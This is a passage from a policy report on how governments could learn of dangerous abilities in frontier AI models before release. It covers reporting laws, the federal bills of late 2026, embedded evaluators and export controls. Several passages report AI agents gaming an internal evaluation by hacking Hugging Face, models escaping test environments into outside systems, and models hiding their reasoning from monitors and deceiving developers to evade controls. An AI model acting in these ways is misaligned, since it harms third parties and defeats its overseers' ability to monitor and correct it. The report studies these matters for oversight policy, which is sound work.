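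- **March 29.** The model passes 10^26 operations. Nothing is due in California or New York, because their laws require no notice when a run crosses the threshold.
- **June 30.** The company sends California its summary on internal use, if it follows the calendar quarters. Staff have been using the model for nine days. If they haven't finished their risk assessment, the first summary to cover the model may be the one of September 30, four weeks after its release.
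- **July 15.** The 2024 proposal would have required another report to BIS, which could then have asked for the results of the June tests. With 30 days to reply, the company might have sent them in the second half of August.
- **September 1.** The company publishes its reports under the state laws and sends the AI Office its model report. The AI Office may be reading about the model's hacking ability for the first time on the day customers start using it.

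Developers can file a notice based on compute early because it doesn't depend on test results, but for the same reason officials learn little from it about the model's abilities. They could still use it to decide which companies to contact, then ask for access once there is a model to test. The Commission could plan its own evaluation around the notice, but a state emergency office probably could not.

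None of these deadlines starts when a developer discovers a new ability. SB 53, for example, was in force during the six weeks when Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally before announcing it. Assuming the model had passed 10^26 operations, a quarterly schedule could have let Anthropic wait until after the announcement to send California a summary covering the model. Federal officials heard about Mythos because the company chose to brief them.

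### The federal bills of late 2026

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals to regulate frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them in Transformer, an AI policy newsletter. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in who tests the models and how early.

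The most developed bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It borrows heavily from California's law, including the threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers with revenue above $50 million that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years would have to send a summary of the risks from internal use to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. They would do this every three months unless the Under Secretary agreed to another schedule. The bill also includes incidents in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls, which a June draft had left out. Developers would have to report any theft of model weights within 72 hours, even if nobody had been hurt.

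Another clause would require a developer to publish a report by the time it gave a new model to chosen partners, unless the partners' main purpose was to help develop or evaluate it. If the release was confidential for security reasons, the developer could delay publication but would have to send the report to the Under Secretary immediately. If this rule had applied when Anthropic's partners were using Mythos Preview in March, and they didn't count as evaluators, the Commerce Department would have received a written account of the model that month.

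The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation. Its staff could see unredacted records, question employees and examine systems, including those for models in internal use. They would report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, at least every six months. If they found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a full one.

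The verification organisations' first assessments could come 18 months or more after the bill became law. Officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers could wait a year after the first licence before hiring one of the organisations.

The July version of the bill would have blocked new state requirements for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Trahan released a revised outline in November that would keep any state law more protective than the federal one. Hashim and colleagues note that Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, and that it contains no binding federal safety standards.

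Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on December 3, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues describe as a full licensing regime. In the example above, the company could not release its model on September 1 unless the regulator had approved it. Independent organisations would check the model, as under the FRONTIER Act, so what officials learned would depend on how well those organisations tested it and how much they reported.

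The SAFE AI Act would let officials examine models the earliest. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released an outline in November and then a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use as well as before release. In the example, they would test the model before June 21, more than two months before the public could use it, without relying on the company's summary. The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and the regulator could limit how fast a company's models gained new capabilities.

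Maloy is a Republican, so this is the only one of the three with current support from both parties. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Beyer said the sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text. The power to halt a model in an emergency would start almost immediately, but most of the legislation's measures would take effect 18 months after passage. At the pace of 2026, developers could release and replace several generations of models in that time.

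Some narrower bills would not cover unreleased models. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill might not have required OpenAI to report that break-in, because it covers only systems offered to others and excludes incidents during structured tests. The agent was running in an internal test and used a model that OpenAI had not released.

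Anthropic has drafted its own bill. It would require developers to test their models and report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department, and outside evaluators to report imminent dangers within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Only a federal judge could stop a model, at the department's request. Anthropic had lost its two best models to an export control letter in June, which may explain why it prefers that a judge decide.

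All of these proposals lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined package in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

### Objections to compulsory reports

Industry groups complain about cost, especially the cost of following many sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035. Nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate also covers every kind of state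 AI law, so it has little bearing on frontier reporting, which affects very few companies. BIS expected its 2024 rule to reach no more than 15 companies.

The complaint about duplication is stronger. After a serious incident, a developer might owe reports to New York, California and Brussels, each with its own definition and deadline, while its engineers were still investigating. A single federal form that states accepted would remove much of the duplication without weakening anyone's rules. The administration has instead tried to remove the state laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, replied that a president cannot eliminate state laws by order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

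Critics also object to how these rules determine which companies are covered. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, opposed the use of compute thresholds. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, defend thresholds as a first filter because a company can tell in advance whether it is covered. However, they want officials to add capability tests and update the thresholds regularly, since more efficient training could produce dangerous models that fall below a fixed threshold. The July FRONTIER Act would not have addressed this problem, because it let the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold but not lower it.

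Leaks are a more serious worry for dual-use capabilities. A frank report on how a model attacks power stations would interest any foreign intelligence service, and one office would hold every major developer's reports. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors tried to reduce this risk by limiting access to staff who need the information. But the July text let the attorney general of any state ask for copies of the confidential reports, including the summaries on internal use, so dozens of offices might have held them. Legislators could reduce the danger by sending states only the incident reports. A report is much less useful to a thief than the model itself, and companies leak information too, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

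The constitutional objection is that the government may not force companies to speak. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation, because it thought the state was making them take positions on controversial subjects. The number of operations in a training run and the share of hacking exercises a model completed are more clearly factual. A developer's judgment that its model poses an acceptable risk is closer to opinion, and the state laws require large developers to publish such judgments. A confidential report to an agency should be easier to defend in court than a public one.

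Laws that block a release face a harder legal test than laws that require a report. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects AI algorithms but not model weights, and that courts would probably accept a licensing scheme for models if Congress authorized it. Secrecy rules for AI research would be much harder to justify. On this reasoning, the approval power in the MONITOR Act might survive a court challenge, and a duty to report would carry even less legal risk.

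Reports are of little use to a government without competent staff to read them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises the July bill for creating the Under Secretary's post in a line of the definitions and collecting fees meant to pay only for the register of companies. Yet the Under Secretary would have to write several sets of rules within 180 days and review every report from a developer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues, about a proposal that would rely on CAISI, that a requirement to check models before release is effective only if the agency has the staff and tools to keep up.

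The institute counts roughly five frontier developers, which would produce about 20 quarterly summaries a year, few enough for a small team to read closely. Checking whether a summary was complete would be much harder. The July bill banned misleading statements only in the reports that developers publish at release, though lying to a federal agency is generally a crime anyway. To find omissions, officials would need people who could test the model themselves, and CAISI is short of money and has no permanent director. An earlier draft of the federal legislation would have written CAISI into law, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). That might help CAISI keep experienced staff.

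Supporters of binding rules reply that voluntary disclosure has already failed. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote that neither the public nor lawmakers have "meaningful insight into what these models can do". The executive branch has had more insight than that, since the NSA had Mythos Preview in April and CAISI has tested unreleased models for years. But its access depends on companies' cooperation, whereas a reporting law would apply even to a developer that had fallen out with the government, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon in February.

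Compulsory reports can also make developers less candid. A company that faces fines of $1 million a day will have lawyers check each sentence, and it may leave out suspicions that it would have shared in a voluntary briefing. The FRONTIER Act would send the reports to the Commerce Department, which took Anthropic's models off the market in June. The bill would give developers some protection by making its emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. That might not have helped Anthropic, because the department's June letter was based on export controls and the danger of foreign military use.

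## Capabilities that exist inside companies before any release

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a model it called Model 2, which its staff used "heavily" for programming, for work by AI agents and for generating data. The company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said it trains many exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release. Officials who wait for a launch would never test such a model, and most rules and agreements for frontier models still depend on some kind of launch.

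### What can happen before release

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on an internal evaluation, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. A government warning timed to a model's release would not have helped Hugging Face. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems.

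A thief can also take the weights as soon as they exist. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches essay critical of Anthropic, quotes the prospectus for the company's stock market listing, in which Anthropic told investors that it had delayed training a new base model for more than a month to better protect its weights against theft. A foreign intelligence service that stole an unreleased model could test it at leisure and might then know more about its abilities than the US government did.

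Developers also use new models to build the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company delegates a growing share of its development work to AI. METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, spent 11 weeks investigating how much this speeds up Anthropic's progress. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased models were involved. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. If an official had first tested Model 2 three months after its training, Anthropic would already have trained two newer models.

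The table gives some gaps between the first public evidence of a model's abilities and the model's release. The true gaps are probably longer, because staff probably knew something earlier.

| Model | Earliest known evidence | Release | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | OpenAI announced test results on December 20, 2024 | April 16, 2025 | Nearly four months |
| OpenAI Astra | By August 10, 2026, OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking ability | Still to come on September 1 | Three weeks |
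| Anthropic Model 2 | Training ended in July 2026 | Unreleased on November 5 | Three months |
| Anthropic Model 3 | Training ended in August or September 2026 | Unreleased on November 5 | Five weeks |
| Anthropic Model 4 | Training ended in September or October 2026 | Unreleased on November 5 | About a week |

OpenAI's Astra is the clearest dual-use case. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached "Critical", the highest level on the company's own risk scale. On September 1, OpenAI said that Astra had reached that level for hacking and that only trusted testers would get its strongest hacking abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Officials could read about this in the news only because OpenAI decided to announce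 it.

The evidence on Anthropic's three models mostly concerns AI research, so officials can't judge from it how good the models are at hacking. Because METR used codenames, outsiders also can't tell whether Model 4 became one of the models Anthropic released on November 9.

### Reports of stronger models inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On November 24, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more capable than their public ones, and that staff were struggling to control these unreleased models in tests. Axios cited more than two dozen people familiar with the internal discussions, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. The sources worried that training teaches models to game their tests, and that models increasingly hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Some thought the companies could fix these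 problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training.

These accounts are anonymous, but public evidence supports the claim about abilities. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other mathematical results. The claim about control is harder for outsiders to check. If it is right, early testing is also less reliable, since a model that misleads its developer's monitors could mislead a government tester too.

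OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Neither company denied having stronger models in these replies.

Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would stop criminals from using the models through a public service, but the models could still be stolen or cause accidents. One compromise under discussion was to offer limited access through business, scientific and mathematical applications, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

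Governments would probably learn less if companies used their models only internally. Customers and independent security researchers would no longer find abilities that the developer had missed, and duties that begin at release would not apply. The confidential summaries on internal use that California requires would be among the few compulsory reports left.

### METR's staff at Anthropic

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September that every frontier developer let outside evaluators work inside the company permanently. The evaluators would check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether the company followed its own safety practices, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had this kind of access.

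Evaluators from METR, an outside group, have Anthropic computers, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic employees can talk to them much as they would to a colleague working on the same risks. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

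METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and company practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require it to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is the outside group looking most directly at weapons-related abilities. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs the company's permission to publish.

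Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Those examiners work for the regulator, whereas METR is a private organisation that Anthropic selected. The arrangement, as Anthropic has described it, provides for publication rather than reports to officials.

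METR has contacts in government. It lists a partnership with the UK AI Security Institute, technical help for the European AI Office, and membership of a NIST consortium and a California cybersecurity task force. METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that its work would feed directly into "government risk tracking". These contacts make it easier for METR to alert officials but don't oblige it to, and its duty of confidentiality to Anthropic limits what it can tell them.

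METR's investigation of Anthropic's research speed, which was separate from the October arrangement, shows how much evidence can be lost before a report reaches readers. METR saw scores for internal models, measurements of computing use and staff surveys, and held about 15 interviews. It then gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR could only tell readers that cuts had been made and which conclusions depended on them. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes METR's account of these terms at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

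Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts on the grounds that the material was commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check and that policymakers struggle to see how fast research is moving inside the companies, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Commercial sensitivity is a sound reason to keep the evidence from the public, but a much weaker reason to stop a few cleared officials from reading the full report in confidence. Congress could also subpoena the report, as the journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested.

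### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16 the company announced narrower agreements with four organisations. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces terms from OpenAI and Apollo Research, and the table draws on these.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
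| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second study still needs an agreed scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
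| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; publishes some findings |

Apollo can query copies of an OpenAI model saved partway through training, and can see relevant code, data and the model's written reasoning. OpenAI may withhold material for security reasons, to protect intellectual property or because sharing it isn't technically feasible, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable.

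Apollo has less freedom to use what employees tell it. It can publish such information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Apollo's staff can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

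Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) reports that the company also said assessors can ask to speak to more people. Short pilots are a reasonable way to begin, but restricting assessors' conversations with employees is a weakness, because an employee who knows about a problem may not want to raise it through the company.

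For dual-use capabilities, what the assessments cover matters even more than these restrictions. All four concern whether OpenAI's models behave as intended and whether the company would notice if they didn't. None of the assessors is assigned to measure how well a model can attack a power station or help design a pathogen, although they might come across such an ability. Officials can read whatever the assessors publish, but the agreements as announced don't provide for a separate report to them. Transluce's findings on internal-only models will stay between Transluce and OpenAI, and officials would have no other way to read them.

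### Auditors and board committees under the White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29 covers training as well as deployment. Each of the six signatories agreed to monitor its models for risks involving hacking, biology and chemistry, and to have an internal team make sure the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses whether the controls operate as intended. An independent board committee receives reports from all of them, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

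If the companies do this well, several more people will know about a dangerous ability before release. But their reports go to the board, and the accord has no provision for sending copies to the government. An auditor could also approve a company's monitoring without measuring the model's abilities. The accord sets no rules on what auditors may see or publish, so this will depend on each company's contract.

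Administration officials met the companies on December 3 and set deadlines. By December 31, 2026, the companies are to hire an external auditor, form the internal team, and announce how they will put the internal controls in place. The board committees should meet by January 31, 2027, and minimum internal standards are due the same day, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so officials could do little under it if a company missed a deadline.

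Officials may learn more from meetings like this one than from the audits. At the same meeting, officials and companies discussed the recent discoveries that weaken some cryptography. A new interagency body, the Super Intelligence Force, is also to consult AI companies and report on risks and opportunities within 120 days of October 4, or by about February 1, 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Its leaders, who include the Director of National Intelligence and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, could ask about unreleased models, but the companies would be free to decline.

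Some officials also distrust the safety evaluators best placed to inform them. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the administration had been sceptical of these evaluators because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development. David Sacks has dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". Even so, some of the evaluators had already met CAISI, which could make technical use of their findings.

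### Employees as a source

Safety staff often see a new ability before any auditor does. In September the researcher Marks resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (Fortune, 2026). Later that month the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). If CISA had also received those warnings, it might have had months to prepare.

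California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing staff responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks if they tell the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for reports inside the company. The protection may not cover an engineer with other duties, or a safety researcher who has seen a worrying capability but can't show that it creates a specific and substantial danger.

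Federal trade secret law has a similar gap. It protects people who confidentially tell an official about a suspected violation of law, but a company breaks no law merely by training a model that is good at hacking. An employee who described the model to the NSA could therefore be taking a legal risk.

OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in. The company said it fired them for sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now hesitate to share information even with outsiders the company has invited in.

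After the Axios report, Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the worried employees. Public hearings would help lawmakers, but they are the wrong place to describe a new way of breaking into computers. A confidential channel to an agency with technical staff would be better for disclosing dual-use capabilities, with protection for people who report in good faith even when nobody has broken the law.

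### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Staff can use the model for alignment, security and safety work during that time. Amodei called the wait an experiment and asked Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

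Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic is known to check the wait, and that the company itself decides what counts as safety work. The criticism is fair, since research that makes a model more reliable often makes it more capable too. METR's staff at Anthropic could probably judge doubtful cases if the company gave them the records. In the same essay, Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", a line thezvi also quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

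Anthropic has not promised to tell officials when the 14-day wait begins or to give them the model during it, and its June promise of expanded access applies before a release, which might never happen. But the wait is a convenient time for a test. If Anthropic gave CAISI access on the first day, CAISI would have two weeks with the model before the model began to speed up work on its successor, which should be enough for a useful first look. Amodei's proposed law would go further by having a government agency or a licensed third party test models.

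### Whether officials should see models earlier

There is a strong case for giving governments access when internal use begins, because by then the model has most of its abilities and its developer may already be running many copies. Companies have shown that outsiders can test unreleased models safely enough for the companies' own purposes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a joint risk review for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models during those months. The review was scheduled by date, independently of any company's launch plans. Government testers could run similar reviews every few months, or whenever a developer begins using a stronger model.

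The case for government access throughout training is weaker. Early versions of a model reveal little about what the finished one will do, and government staff stationed permanently at a company would see many of its commercial secrets. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies. That might be worth the intrusion if developers started using partly trained models for serious work. Otherwise, officials could get most of the benefit by testing a few late versions.

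Leaks are the most obvious danger. Every additional person with access is another target for foreign spies, and information about an unreleased model could also be valuable to investors now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly. Testing on the developer's premises would reduce the risk, because officials would take away their results but not the weights. Classified tests would still need a copy of the model on a system that the developer can't observe.

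Political pressure is harder to prevent. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that investors and executives complained about ad hoc decisions in June, when the government was deciding who could use the new models. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said it was hard to build with "a moving target". Officials who saw models during training would have more chances to make informal demands, including about a model's political opinions. A law could limit these officials to testing for named dangers and require them to record any change they request.

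The military might also want an unreleased model for itself. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing some uses, and that hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. A company could reasonably worry that if it showed the Pentagon a powerful hacking model, the Pentagon would demand it. The NSA both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, so it might prefer to keep a newly found flaw secret and exploit it. Letting CAISI examine models first and barring agencies from using test copies in operations would ease both worries.

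## Whether dual-use criteria for weights and compute can be set without testing the models

To test a model early, officials need the developer's cooperation or a law that Congress has not yet passed. They would need neither if they could decide which AI exports to control without testing the models. US officials already do this with AI chips. In January 2025 they also wrote a control on model weights based on training compute, but they never enforced it.

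### How officials write an export control

The Commerce Control List describes the dual-use goods, software and technology that may need a US export licence. Entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives the entry's limits and history, which show how officials develop an export control.

1. They choose a property they can measure. For chips it is total processing performance (TPP), the number of trillions of operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

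2. They set a limit. The stricter part of 3A090 covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density, roughly TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is 5.92 or more. The density limit makes it harder to avoid the control by spreading computing power over several smaller chips.

3. They decide who needs a licence and who is exempt, which can depend on the country, the buyer or the purpose. For example, BIS guidance warns Americans that they may need permission to provide support that they know could help train AI models for Chinese companies.

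4. They revise the entry. BIS introduced its AI chip controls in October 2022, changed the technical limits in 2023, clarified the rules in April 2024 and added controls on high-speed memory that December.

An exporter can usually classify its own product by comparing the data sheet with the entry, and can ask BIS if it isn't sure.

Chip performance and training compute describe the resources that go into a model. A control could instead depend on what the finished model can do, such as take over a computer through an unknown flaw.

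### The case for measuring inputs

BIS issued its first AI chip controls on October 7, 2022, almost eight weeks before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Officials needed to know that leading models required many advanced chips and that Chinese companies would struggle to make those chips, but they didn't need to know what any particular model could do.

Developers set a compute budget before training begins, so they can tell officials months in advance that a model will pass a compute limit, without handing over the model.

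In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo suggest judging a criterion by how closely it tracks the risk, how hard it is to get around, how clear it is to the companies concerned and how well it adapts to change. They rate training compute well on the first three because larger models are generally more capable, a developer can't easily reach the frontier without a large training run, and most companies know roughly how much compute they have used. Compute does worse on adaptability because a fixed threshold doesn't adjust when training methods improve.

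### AI chip controls in late 2026

Even the chip limits have needed frequent changes. The 2022 limits were based on both a chip's processing speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia then made a version of its A100 chip for China, the A800, with the same processing speed but slower connections. BIS dropped the connection test in 2023 and added the density limit.

Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP of about 2,370 was just below another limit of 2,400. Officials had measured processing power, which matters most for training, and paid less attention to memory speed. The H20 could read its memory faster than the much more powerful H100, which made it good at running trained models. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China.

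Under the January 2026 rule, BIS will consider licences for China case by case if a chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X fall within these limits. By AMD's published figures, the MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so BIS seems to have set the limit just above an existing product. An independent laboratory in the United States must also check the chip's performance and security before export (BIS, 2026). This is much easier than testing a model, whose measured performance depends on how skilfully the tester prompts it.

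A further rule took effect on November 19, 2026, to stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips through data centres in other countries. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Sites that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting its chips between buildings.

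The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to several more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, with exceptions for some American companies. It exempts computing used only to recommend products or content. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that if a foreign data centre won't provide enough information about its customers, BIS will presume that the exporter knew about a prohibited use.

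The limit is low by the standards of frontier training. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that an exemption for small orders in the 2025 rule allowed more than twice as much computing power. The law firm also doubts that existing law supports every part of the new rule, because BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export. But officials can apply the limit without examining a model, because they need only the chip's specifications, the number of chips and the names of the customers.

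### The 2025 control on model weights

On January 15, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule set worldwide licensing requirements for advanced AI chips and created an entry, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with 10^26 or more operations. The entry covered only closed models, whose developers had not published the weights.

BIS called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and promised to consider better measures as they became available. It chose a threshold of 10^26 operations partly because smaller models were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers. The government's technical experts also predicted that the next generation of models, trained with about that much compute, would make it significantly easier to develop weapons and carry out cyberattacks, though no model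 of that scale had yet been released.

BIS would refuse a licence by default, reasoning that a single leak could permanently give a terrorist group a model's abilities. An exception let companies based in the United States or 18 partner countries, including Britain, Japan and Germany, move weights to most of the world if they met security requirements. The rule also covered foreign models trained on chips made with American technology. It added no new restriction on using a model over the internet, which was what the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic mainly restricted.

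BIS exempted open-weight models because it knew of none above the limit and judged that, for the time being, their benefits outweighed their risks. Small companies, independent safety researchers and people defending computer networks could use them. The exemption also covered developers who trained an open model further, if they added no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of a reference amount, whichever was higher. BIS described this as relatively little additional training, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4 from scratch.

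Another exemption still depended on testing. BIS did not want to control a closed model that was weaker than the best open one, since anyone could download the open one. So the AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI, and the Energy Department would have had to judge which open model was best. Exporters could classify their own models using published guidance or ask for a ruling.

The legal text turned this comparison back into a number of operations. It exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than developers would need to match the best open model on a combination of widely used benchmarks. BIS explained that closed models weaker than the best open model would be exempt, but this explanation matches the legal text only if all developers train about equally efficiently. Suppose a Chinese company matched the best open model with 5 × 10^25 operations, while an American company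 used 2 × 10^26 to train a weaker closed model. Read literally, the text might still have required a licence for the American model.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, after industry and allied governments protested. The November 2026 rule formally removed most of it, including 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The United States therefore has detailed published limits for AI chips but no longer has one for model weights.

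### How well compute predicts an ability

Suppose the first model that can break into a well-defended company network needs 10^26 operations to train, and better methods reduce the compute needed for that ability threefold each year. After t years, a developer would need 10^26/3^t operations. The table also shows how long the training would take on 750 H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed. The November 2026 rule lets a foreign data centre offer Chinese companies about that many H100s without a licence under that rule.

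| Years later | Operations needed | Training time on 750 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10.7 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3.6 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 14 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 5 months |

After one year, a control on the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would already miss a model with the dual-use capability. After three years, a developer could train such a model on a number of chips that officials considered harmless when they set the limit.

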